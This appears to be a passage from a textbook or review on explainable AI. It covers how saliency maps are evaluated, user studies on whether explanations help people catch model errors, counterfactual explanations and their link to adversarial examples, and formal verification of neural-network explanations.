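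Most real models have no planted fault, so there is no ideal map to compare with. Researchers, including Colin and colleagues, often use a deletion test instead. They remove the highest-ranked pixels in steps, for example by blacking them out, and the faster the model's score falls, the better the map. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good map makes the score rise quickly. The area under the score curve summarises each test in one number.

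These tests depend only on the order in which a method ranks the features. For the applicant who scores 1.0, both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients rank income first, low debt second and the postcode third. Deleting the features in that order lowers the score to 0.3, then leaves it unchanged, then lowers it to 0.2. The two methods therefore get the same result, although the gradient gives low debt 0.4 and Integrated Gradients gives it 0.2.

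Deleting pixels also creates unnatural images. As Sundararajan and colleagues point out, the score may fall because the network wasn't trained on anything like a photograph with blacked-out areas. In that case, the fall is weak evidence that the missing pixels mattered in the original. Researchers can retrain the network on damaged images, but they are then testing a different network.

Binder and colleagues replaced patches of the image with blurred copies, which look more natural than black squares. In their test, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, although Guided Backpropagation had done worse than those two methods in the randomisation check.

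The two results are compatible because randomisation tests whether a map depends on the model's weights, while deletion tests whether the highest-ranked pixels affect the score. On an ordinary photograph, a map that only outlines the main object could do well in a deletion test, because the score usually depends on that object. Such a map would be least useful for a model that relies on a watermark rather than the object.

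### Which question a map answers

Maps sometimes disagree because they are answers to different questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) separates "why husky?" from "why husky and not shih-tzu?", and both from broader questions such as "why dog?". Fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but do little to explain why a model classifies the animal as a dog and not a cat. A viewer who doesn't know which question a map answers can easily misread it.

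A simple way to see why a model prefers one label to another is to take the gradient of the difference between their scores. A pixel that supports both labels equally then gets a gradient of zero. The ordinary gradient for "husky" would highlight that pixel, even though the pixel gives no reason to prefer "husky" to "shih-tzu".

Ordinary deletion tests record the score of only one label. Elisha and colleagues add a test for pairs of labels. They delete the pixels that a map marks as favoring label B over label A, then measure how far A's probability exceeds B's. The table shows their results for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on ImageNet photographs.

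| Method | Deletion test (lower is better) | Test for pairs of labels (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 11.41 | 25.07 |
| Score-CAM | 14.59 | 22.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 14.73 | 22.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18.45 | 13.48 |
| SHAP | 20.29 | 15.91 |

Score-CAM resembles Grad-CAM but weights each grid by masking the image with it instead of using gradients. Iterated Integrated Attributions extends Integrated Gradients to several layers of the network. It came first in both tests, but some of the researchers who devised the tests also invented it. It ranked third, behind Score-CAM and Grad-CAM, on CDROP, an older test for pairs. Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign that CDROP is flawed, but it could equally be a sign that their own test is.

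Below first place, the ranking depends on the test. Integrated Gradients ranks above SHAP in the deletion test but below it on pairs of labels, and Score-CAM and Grad-CAM also swap places. The researchers had to adapt the methods to produce maps for pairs, so the second column partly measures how well those adaptations work. They found the same trends when they repeated the tests with blur and noise instead of black pixels, so the ranking is less likely to come from the black pixels alone.

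A map for pairs might have helped Colin and colleagues' participants with the foxes, because it would leave out whatever the two species share.

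## Whether visual explanations help people catch wrong outputs

A heat map can accurately show which part of an image a model used even when the model's output is wrong. For example, a model may use the right patch of lung but classify it incorrectly. For people to catch errors, the maps must therefore be accurate and also look different when the output is wrong.

### How far a sensible map should raise confidence

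Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its heat maps look sensible for 90% of its right outputs and 80% of its wrong ones. The table shows what to expect from 1,000 outputs.

| Heat map | Right outputs | Wrong outputs | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks sensible | 720 | 160 | 82% |
| Looks odd | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| All | 800 | 200 | 80% |

If 80% of outputs are right, and the map looks sensible for 90% of right outputs and 80% of wrong ones, then by Bayes' rule seeing a sensible map should raise a person's confidence in an output only from 80% to about 82%. To raise confidence to 95%, the map would have to look sensible for only 19% of wrong outputs.

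An odd map is a stronger signal, but it is hard to use. Two thirds of the outputs with odd maps are still right, so overruling the model on those cases helps only if the person is right more than two thirds of the time. The other 160 errors have sensible maps and go unnoticed.

Many models also output a confidence score. The baseline should then be the model's accuracy at that level of confidence, and the map is useful only if it helps people judge the output better than they could from that figure alone.

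### False alarms on chest X-rays

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether heat maps help catch errors beyond what confidence alone does. They trained a convolutional network on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then evaluated it there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Depending on the site, 47% to 64% of the findings it flagged were false alarms.

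The researchers scored each Grad-CAM map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest. The table shows how often a randomly chosen correct flag would score higher than a randomly chosen false alarm. Random scoring would give 50%.

| Test site | Map's focus on the chest | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 48.4% | 64.6% |
| Stanford | 48.7% | 60.7% |
| Hanoi | 61.8% | 68.5% |

Adding the map score to a confidence-based error detector calibrated at the NIH did not meaningfully improve the detector at any site and made it worse in Hanoi. Among flags with similar confidence, those with more focused maps were slightly more likely to be false alarms at the NIH but more likely to be correct in Hanoi. The researchers attribute much of this reversal to the hospitals' different mixes of findings.

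These maps had passed a test in which the model's weights were scrambled, so they did depend on what the network had learned. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that the maps failed to expose errors because a confident false alarm, like a correct detection, comes from what looks like strong evidence in the chest. However, their score was coarse. A radiologist might reject a map that highlights the wrong part of the chest, but the study didn't test this because it had no human readers.

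### Convincing explanations of wrong predictions

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested 950 people in 19 studies. In one task, people saw a photograph and an explanation of the model's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the names of the predicted classes so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about birds or everyday objects.

Only Grad-CAM is post-hoc. BagNet produces its heat map as part of classifying the image, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with patches from training photographs. The last column applies the results to a model that is right 80% of the time.

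| Explanation | Right predictions that people accepted | Wrong predictions that people accepted | Chance that an accepted prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 81% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 84% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 85% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 81% |
| Grad-CAM, everyday images | 70.8% | 55.2% | 84% |
| BagNet, everyday images | 66.0% | 64.4% | 80% |

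Kim and colleagues attribute people's acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. But nobody in the study judged predictions without explanations, so we can't tell from the results whether the explanations made people more trusting. People may instead have accepted wrong predictions because the explanations looked much like those for correct ones.

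In a second task, people saw heat maps for four possible labels side by side and chose the label they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of bird images, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When asked instead which label the model had chosen, they answered correctly for 53.6% of the images it got wrong. The maps gave people some idea of which label the model had chosen, but hardly helped them find the right one when the model was wrong.

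*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hides the activation values that prototype models use. This may make the test unfair to ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, but it doesn't affect the Grad-CAM results.

### Heat maps against example photographs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 people whether a model's labels were right. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the model's confidence. Most people also saw one kind of visual aid, and the others, who saw none, provided the missing comparison.

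Two of the aids were heat maps made from the model, one with Grad-CAM and the other with Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the part of the image that most supports the label. The third was a map, made without the model, of whatever stood out in the photograph. The fourth was a set of three similar training photographs with the same label. The table gives people's accuracy on a test in which two thirds of the labels were wrong. Half of those wrong labels were due to the researchers subtly altering the image to fool the model.

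| Visual aid | Everyday images | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map made without the model | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Heat maps looked more useful when the researchers left out the altered images and weighted the rest to match how often each kind occurs. On everyday images, a program that accepted labels above a fixed confidence level was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people with heat maps reached up to 88.8%. But people with the maps made without the model also beat the program by at least about 6 points. Those maps may have helped by drawing attention to the main object, which a map can do without explaining the model.

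The example photographs let people compare the image directly with the label. If a model mistakes a bee-eater for a lorikeet, three pictures of real lorikeets make the mistake easy to see. The photographs helped less with similar dog breeds. On the altered dog images, people did best with the confidence score alone, because the examples often showed a breed they couldn't tell from the right one.

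### Seeing the answer first and the explanation afterwards

People usually see an explanation together with the AI's answer, so it is easy to credit the explanation with help that came from the answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, each asking for the missing panel of a pattern. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a heat map or a written rationale, and they could change their answer after each step.

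| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but no more confident. The explanation then raised their confidence, though their accuracy did not improve. In an analysis of 206 trials, students were right 33.7% of the time when the AI was wrong, both before and after they saw the explanation. Every student saw an explanation at the last step, so some of the added confidence might have come from looking at the puzzle again.

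In a second experiment, the researchers divided 100 students among five conditions and chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten. Students without AI scored 24.6%. Those with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, and heat maps, written rationales and probabilities made no significant difference. With only 20 students in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

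### Studies with clinicians

A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons that found much the same pattern, even though doctors know much more about their images than students know about abstract puzzles and so might benefit more from a heat map. The neurosurgeons' diagnostic accuracy was 82.5% when working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad heat map as well. When the explanations led them to change their minds, 31% of the changes were incorrect.

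In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, wrong AI predictions about genetic syndromes lowered users' performance by 0.205 with explanations and 0.213 without, so the explanations did almost nothing to reduce the effect of the AI's errors.

Doctors may still find explanations appealing. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who gave the best ratings to a box around the relevant area combined with a written report. Across all the types of explanation tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses, though that figure alone doesn't show that the explanations caused the trust.

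Some results are more favourable. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 dermatology clinicians each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that also listed the visual signs it had detected. Those who saw heat maps as well were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the rest. With so few clinicians, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09).

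*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations based on local features than with prototypes. This is roughly the opposite of what Nguyen and colleagues found with everyday images, so the best form of explanation may depend on what the viewer already knows. The radiologist comparison doesn't show whether either form is better than the AI's answer alone.

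### When an explanation makes the answer cheaper to check

These disappointing results fit Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation improves decisions only if it makes the answer easier to check. The same form of explanation can do this on one task but not on another. If a model says where Albert Einstein was born, a reader can check the answer by reading the relevant sentence highlighted in a trusted encyclopedia. But if it classifies a film review as positive, highlighted praise for the special effects isn't enough to confirm that, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

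Fok and Weld describe two ways in which explanations of a model's reasoning fall short. If the model gives a wrong answer for a credible reason, the explanation doesn't alert people to the error. The model can also give a correct answer for a bad reason, and a person who spots the bad reason may then reject the answer or, at best, have to solve the problem from scratch.

Suppose an AI says which of three exits from a maze is nearest. Their account predicts that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help a person check the answer, but that drawing only the path to the AI's chosen exit wouldn't help much, because the person would still have to find the other two paths.

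Questions about documents are a good place to look for such benefits. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExVQA, a model that answers questions about a scanned page. It first marks the relevant areas with a heat map, then draws a box around the predicted location of the answer, and finally reads the answer using only what is inside the box. The box is therefore part of how the model works, unlike a post-hoc explanation.

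The researchers showed 17 people six answers each, four right and two wrong. People judged 88% of the right answers and 9% of the wrong ones to be correct. If people judged the answers of a model that is right 80% of the time at these rates, an answer they accepted would have an almost 98% chance of being right, compared with 81% for Grad-CAM and birds in HIVE.

This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Nobody judged the answers without a box, and people could read the whole page, so they might have caught the errors anyway. The researchers didn't report how long the checks took, and the figure for wrong answers comes from only two examples.

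Some errors are also much easier to check than others. In one example, CoExVQA put the box around the right number but read 10,596 as 10,646, which anyone can see by looking inside the box. In another, the question asked for a company's name but the box contained the title of a consumer test, so the reader had to search the rest of the page for the name. When people answered six further questions using the box and heat map, without seeing the model's answer, they succeeded 88% of the time if the model had been right and 15% if it had been wrong.

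The extra transparency came with lower accuracy. On one large set of documents, CoExVQA gave the exact correct answer to 61% of questions, compared with 80% for a standard model that didn't show its evidence.

A third experiment by Cohen and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the theory. They gave 80 students logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with answers from an AI that was right on 60% of them. Students who also saw the AI's written rationales scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers. They also corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, while the answers-only group corrected 27.5%.

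Fok and Weld had classified written rationales for an earlier logic task as explanations that don't allow checking. These rationales may have made checking easier, since a reader can check a logical argument step by step, but reclassifying them for that reason would again mean deciding what counts as checkable after seeing the results. Students who saw rationales written by experts also had an argument to check, yet they scored only 55.5%. A better test would measure how long people take to check an answer with each explanation, and then predict which explanations will help a new group.

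### Over-reliance and justified trust

Researchers usually say that people over-rely on an AI when they accept a wrong output. Fok and Weld object that this definition judges a decision by its outcome. Suppose two loan applicants have identical details and the AI recommends both, but only one repays. By the usual definition, a lender who followed the advice over-relied on the AI only for the applicant who didn't repay, although nothing distinguished the two applicants beforehand.

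They prefer to ask whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. For example, someone who is right 70% of the time without help has good reason to accept the outputs of the model from the start of this section when the heat map looks sensible, because the model is then right 82% of the time. That includes the 160 outputs that turn out to be wrong. When the map looks odd, the model is right only 67% of the time, so the person should decide alone, provided these cases aren't unusually hard for people too. A specialist who is right 90% of the time in both groups of cases would over-rely on the model by deferring to it in either group.

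Trust in an AI is justified in this sense when it matches the evidence about whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. If an explanation makes people accept right and wrong outputs equally often, it increases their trust without giving them more evidence. It can still raise their average score if the AI is more accurate than they are, so a higher score doesn't prove that people are catching errors.

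People can over-rely on an AI even when it gives no explanation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but the mammograms contained evidence against the wrong ones.

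## Testing which input changes alter the output

Anyone who can query a model can change an input and see whether the output changes. A perturbation test changes or hides parts of the input and records the effect. A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that flips the output. A search for a sufficient reason looks for a set of features that, when held constant, keeps the output the same whatever values the other features take.

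### Changing one feature at a time

In *VeriX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) define the sensitivity of an output to feature i as

sensitivity(i) = f(x) − f(x′)

where x′ is the original input x with only feature i replaced. For images, they replace a pixel either with zero or with its opposite brightness. The choice matters. In pictures of white digits on black, the background pixels are mostly zero already, so setting them to zero would make the background look irrelevant. Wu and colleagues therefore reversed the brightness for digits.

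The table shows what happens when each answer on the lender's form is switched for two applicants.

| Answer switched | Applicant with only a steady income (0.5, declined) | Applicant with all three features (1.0, approved) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0.2, declined | 0.3, declined |
| Low debt | 0.9, approved | 0.6, approved |
| Listed postcode | 0.6, approved | 0.9, approved |

If we look only at decisions, income seems to be the only feature that matters for the applicant with all three. But if that applicant takes on debt and also moves to an unlisted postcode, the score falls to 0.5 and the lender declines. Two features may be irrelevant one at a time but critical together (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, *FAME*, 2026). Testing pairs of features would catch this case, but an image of 10,000 pixels has about 50 million pairs, and some outputs depend on three or more features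 at once.

### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people statements such as "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." To find one, they search for the input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input, and y′ is the output the person wants. Squaring the gap penalises large misses heavily.
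- d(x, x′) is the distance between the original input and the changed one, so the search prefers small changes.
- λ sets how much reaching the target matters compared with staying close. In practice, the software solves for x′, raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′.

The distance function decides what counts as small. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

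where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies between people. Dividing by it makes a change cheap if the feature varies a lot anyway. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squared ones, favours changing a few features and leaving the rest alone.

A poor distance function can produce unrealistic suggestions. In one test, a small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades, and a search looked for the changes that would give a student an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the suggested change for one student was to raise a previous grade average of 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that usually stops at about 4. Adjusting the distance for how much each feature varies changed the suggestion to a grade average of 2.9 and a much better entrance exam score.

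The suggested formula doesn't work for the lender. If more than half of all applicants give the same answer to a yes/no question, the median absolute deviation is zero, and the formula divides by zero. We can simply count each switched answer as a distance of 1. For the declined applicant with only a steady income, the best answer then depends on the target:

| Option | Total for a target of 0.6 | Total for a target of 0.9 |
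|---|---|---|
| Change nothing (0.5) | 0.01λ | 0.16λ |
| Listed postcode (0.6) | 1 | 1 + 0.09λ |
| Low debt (0.9) | 1 + 0.09λ | 1 |

Once λ is large enough, a target of 0.6 leads to advice to move house, and a target of 0.9 leads to advice to pay off debt. If the search uses only decisions, the two options tie. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which avoids the arbitrary choice.

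An applicant can use a counterfactual explanation without understanding the model, but whoever searches for one usually needs the model's gradients. Most search methods are also heuristics, according to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), so they may not find the smallest change that alters the output. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) shows how this could mislead an applicant. A search that stops at a nearby input instead of the nearest one might return a change that includes switching the applicant's gender. The applicant would then think gender had mattered even if it had no effect.

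### What applicants and auditors can learn from a counterfactual

The declined applicant learns that either low debt or a listed postcode would be enough for approval. Low debt is the safer route because it would raise the score to 0.9, while a listed postcode would raise it to 0.6, just above the cut-off of 0.55. This advice holds only for the current model, which may have changed by the time the applicant has paid off the debt.

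The postcode counterfactual proves to an auditor that the lender uses a spurious feature, because two applications that differ only in their postcode get different decisions. Unlike a LIME weight or a heat map, this finding involves no approximation, so it can't be an artefact of a poor fit.

A counterfactual that doesn't change a feature is not evidence that the model ignores it. For the applicant with all three features, the smallest change that flips the decision is losing the steady income, with the postcode left as it is. Wachter and colleagues found a similar result in their grade model. When they restricted race to its two recorded values, every counterfactual for a black student changed the student's race to white, but counterfactuals for white students from the same model never changed race. A lender that wanted to hide its use of postcodes could show declined applicants only the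 counterfactual about debt. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistical analysis is likely to be better than individual explanations at uncovering systematic bias.

### Whether counterfactuals help people

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 7% of papers proposing counterfactual methods tested them on users. Earlier studies have had conflicting results on whether counterfactuals improve people's performance, although people tend to say the explanations are useful.

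In one study, 236 participants estimated house prices with help from an AI. One group saw no explanations, and another saw feature importance scores. A third saw ordinary counterfactuals, which give a single changed value for a feature, and a fourth saw counterfactuals that give a range of values.

Participants first saw the AI's price and the explanation, then estimated the true price. Only those who saw ranges did significantly better than the group without explanations. The result for single values was not significant (p = 0.079). Participants then predicted the AI's price for new houses without explanations, and no group did significantly better than another. Finally, they chose whether to let the AI make the estimate. Those who had seen ranges chose the AI more often, but only when they had full information about the house.

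Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are superior, but they found no significant differences between the types of explanation. Participants' better price estimates may not mean that they understood the model better. The AI tended to be more accurate than they were, so they could have improved just by staying closer to its price. That would also explain why they got no better at predicting the AI.

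*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a loan study, found that counterfactuals reduced people's understanding of parts of the interface. Six participants called the counterfactuals helpful and six called them unclear.

A change that is small in mathematical distance can still take a lot of effort for the person who has to make it. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), which tested 41 people in realistic credit applications, argues for measures of effort that fit the individual user. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) used ratings by 206 people and found that more detailed explanations weren't necessarily less satisfying, which weakens the case for methods that treat the fewest changes as best.

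### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. Searching for one is nearly the same as searching for a counterfactual, because both involve finding a small change to the input that gives a different output. Wachter and colleagues call one standard kind of adversarial change "a counterfactual by a different name". *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent.

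If adding a few faint dots to an image makes a digit classifier label a 0 as a 5, the change is faithful to the model but doesn't look like a reason to a person. Researchers have proposed several ways to distinguish such changes from ones that do.

Realism is one proposed test for telling counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual should describe a possible world, whereas adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real ones. They also note that adversarial methods usually make tiny changes to many features. Browne and Swift reply in *Semantics and explanation* (2020) that adversarial attacks also work in the physical world, and that a badly chosen distance measure makes an explanation less relevant but does not stop it from being an explanation. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*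 (2025) weakens the test further, warning that even a search limited to realistic images can produce adversarial examples by exploiting small local quirks of the classifier. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) tries to avoid adversarial examples by using a distance measure that these quirks affect less.

Browne and Swift consider counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally equivalent, but say they differ in what the features mean. People can understand a change in income, but not a change in 3,000 pixel values. Freiesleben objects that researchers have made adversarial examples for tabular data with meaningful features, and sensible counterfactuals for images.

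Others distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples by purpose, saying that people use the first to inform and the second to deceive. Freiesleben replies that a definition shouldn't depend on how someone intends to use the object. An applicant might use a counterfactual to learn how to trick the bank, for example by claiming to own two more pets.

According to Freiesleben, an adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. A perfect digit classifier would have no adversarial examples, though it would still have counterfactuals, such as a 3 redrawn until it is a 9. A smaller difference is that a counterfactual has to be the closest change, whereas an attack only has to be close enough. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) rejects misclassification as the criterion and uses the size of the change instead. When training a model, it treats counterfactuals whose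 changes stay within a small limit as adversarial examples.

Freiesleben's definition is the clearest of these, but applying it requires knowing the correct answer. Suppose the declined applicant moves to a listed postcode and gets the loan. The postcode has no bearing on repayment, so the correct decision is the same before and after the move. If the applicant won't repay, the new approval is a mistake and the changed application is adversarial. If the applicant will repay, the original refusal was the mistake and the change is an ordinary counterfactual. In both cases, the auditor learns that the postcode affects the lender's decision.

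### Features that are enough to fix the output

Counterfactuals identify changes that matter. Sufficient reasons identify changes that don't. A set of features A is a sufficient reason for the output f(x) if

x′ agrees with x on every feature in A ⇒ f(x′) = f(x)

for every allowed input x′. The same idea also goes by the names "abductive explanation" and "PI-explanation", as *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) notes. An anchor is a looser version that has to hold for only 95% or so of sampled inputs.

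The applicant with all three features has two smallest sufficient reasons: steady income with low debt, and steady income with a listed postcode. These are the same two rules that the anchor search could return. No single feature is enough, and low debt with a listed postcode scores only 0.3 without a steady income. The applicant can therefore move to an unlisted postcode or take on high debt without changing the decision, but not both. A change flips the decision only if it breaks both reasons, as losing the steady income does.

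The refusal of the applicant with only a steady income has one smallest sufficient reason, the combination of an unlisted postcode and high debt. Changing either one reverses the decision.

VeriX finds a sufficient reason by going through the features one by one. For each feature, it checks whether the output could change if that feature varied along with all those already set aside as irrelevant. If the output can't change, VeriX sets the feature aside too. Otherwise, it keeps the feature in the explanation, and the input that changed the output serves as a counterfactual.

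The order in which features are tested affects the result. For the applicant with all three features, testing the postcode first eliminates it and leaves income and low debt as the explanation. Testing debt first leaves income and the postcode. VeriX starts with the feature to which the output is least sensitive, because this tends to produce shorter explanations. Here that feature is the postcode, so VeriX would return income and low debt, which leaves out the lender's spurious feature.

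This procedure guarantees that no feature in the result can be dropped, but not that the result is the shortest possible. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example in which two features together form a sufficient reason that can't be shortened, although a third feature is sufficient on its own. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) explains that finding the shortest reason is computationally much harder.

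### Which inputs are possible

All these methods can produce inputs that couldn't exist. The dataset used by Wachter and colleagues recorded race as 0 or 1, but their search at first returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Restricting each feature to valid values fixes this problem but doesn't rule out impossible combinations. *The State of Post-Hoc Local XAI Techniques for Image Processing* (Poh, Keoh and Li, 2024) points out that nobody can change their body mass index while keeping the same height and weight. Similarly, a person who needs a higher income may have to change jobs, which could alter other answers on a loan form.

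Ruling out impossible inputs can greatly change an explanation. Suppose everyone with low debt also has a steady income. Low debt alone is then a sufficient reason for approval, because every real applicant with low debt scores at least 0.9. This explanation is shorter and holds for the lender's current customers, but it leaves out the formula's dependence on income, so it would fail for someone with low debt and no steady income. The shorter explanation may be more useful to an applicant, but an auditor who wants to know how the model will treat new groups needs the longer one that includes income.

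Using real cases is one way to keep counterfactuals realistic. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) picks the most similar training example with a different label. That example may differ from the original in many ways, and someone still has to check that the model gives it the other label.

### What random tests can rule out

Suppose an auditor makes 300 random changes to an input and the output never changes. If a share p of such changes would flip the output, the chance of seeing no flips is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1% this is 4.9%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below about 1%. Lowering this limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests.

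The limit applies only to changes drawn independently in the same way as the tests, and it doesn't rule out rare flips. For example, a model might take a form with 30 yes/no answers and flip its output only when ten particular answers all change. If each test switches each answer independently with a probability of one half, only about one test in 1,024 will cause a flip, and 300 tests have about a 75% chance of missing it. Someone with the model's gradients can use them to guide the search and may find the combination quickly.

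Wu, Wu and Barrett tested anchors for 100 images of handwritten digits and 100 of traffic signs. They kept the part of each image that its anchor marked as sufficient and replaced the rest with other images. The table shows the share of anchors for which the label never changed. The last column shows the expected result for an anchor that holds exactly 95% of the time.

| Replacements tried | Digits | Traffic signs | Expected at 95% |
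|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 72% | 60% |
| 100 | 52% | 23% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 40% | 16% | Almost 0% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 15% | Almost 0% |

The anchors were more accurate than the required 95%, which would allow about 50 failures in 1,000 tests. But a user who stopped after ten tests would have thought many of them were completely reliable. When one "keep right" sign was given a new background, the network classified it as "yield" with 99.92% confidence.

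### Proving that no nearby change flips the output

Formal verification can prove that no input within a stated region flips the decision. For an applicant with a steady income and low debt, two calculations show that the score stays between 0.9 and 1.0 for all of the infinitely many postcode values between 0 and 1, so it can't fall below the cut-off.

For an image classifier, the region usually contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a limit ε. The label c is stable if its score stays above the score of every other label throughout the region. A typical solver works as follows:

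1. It calculates a cautious lower bound on the gap between the score for c and the next highest score. If the bound is above zero, the label is stable.
2. If not, it searches the region for an image that gets a different label.
3. If it finds none, it splits the problem into two cases and repeats the process for each. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, so the solver can treat "positive" and "negative" separately for one unit, which makes the bounds tighter.

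The number of cases can double with each split, so solvers need a time limit. They also need the model's weights, which an outside auditor may not have. A full explanation is harder to compute than a single proof because it can take a separate query for every pixel.

VeriX worked on small networks. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a successor, VeriX+, which tests pixels in batches and in a better order. It made explanations for traffic signs 38% smaller and cut the time to explain digits by 90%. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) applied their method, FaVeX, to a network with 17 million weights and about 230,000 units of the kind described above. FaVeX puts a pixel in a separate "unknown" group when the solver runs out of time.

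| Method | Images | Largest change per pixel | Average time per image | Pixels in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | Digits | 5% | 3 minutes | 181 |
| VeriX | Traffic signs | 0.5% | 14 minutes | 357 |
| FaVeX | Digits | 25% | 74 minutes | 457, of which 249 unknown |
| FaVeX | Small colour photographs | 6% | 109 minutes | 733, of which 266 unknown |

Each FaVeX figure is an average over only three images, and the network had been trained specifically to make its stability provable. With the older definition, which has no "unknown" group, each photograph took more than seven hours.

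Boumazouza and colleagues save time with FAME, a method that relies mainly on the cautious bounds. It can set aside many pixels at once because it bounds their combined effect. The resulting explanation is always sufficient but may include unnecessary pixels. They used FAME to produce the first such explanations for a ResNet image classifier, on the same kind of small photographs.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification an open problem. The competition's benchmarks include a large image classifier, VGG16, and a vision transformer, but solvers only have to answer individual questions about these networks, not produce whole explanations. They also note that a proof about a network may not hold for the software that runs it, because many solvers reason about exact numbers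 while computers round them. An input very close to the boundary between two labels may therefore get a different label depending on how the software does the arithmetic.

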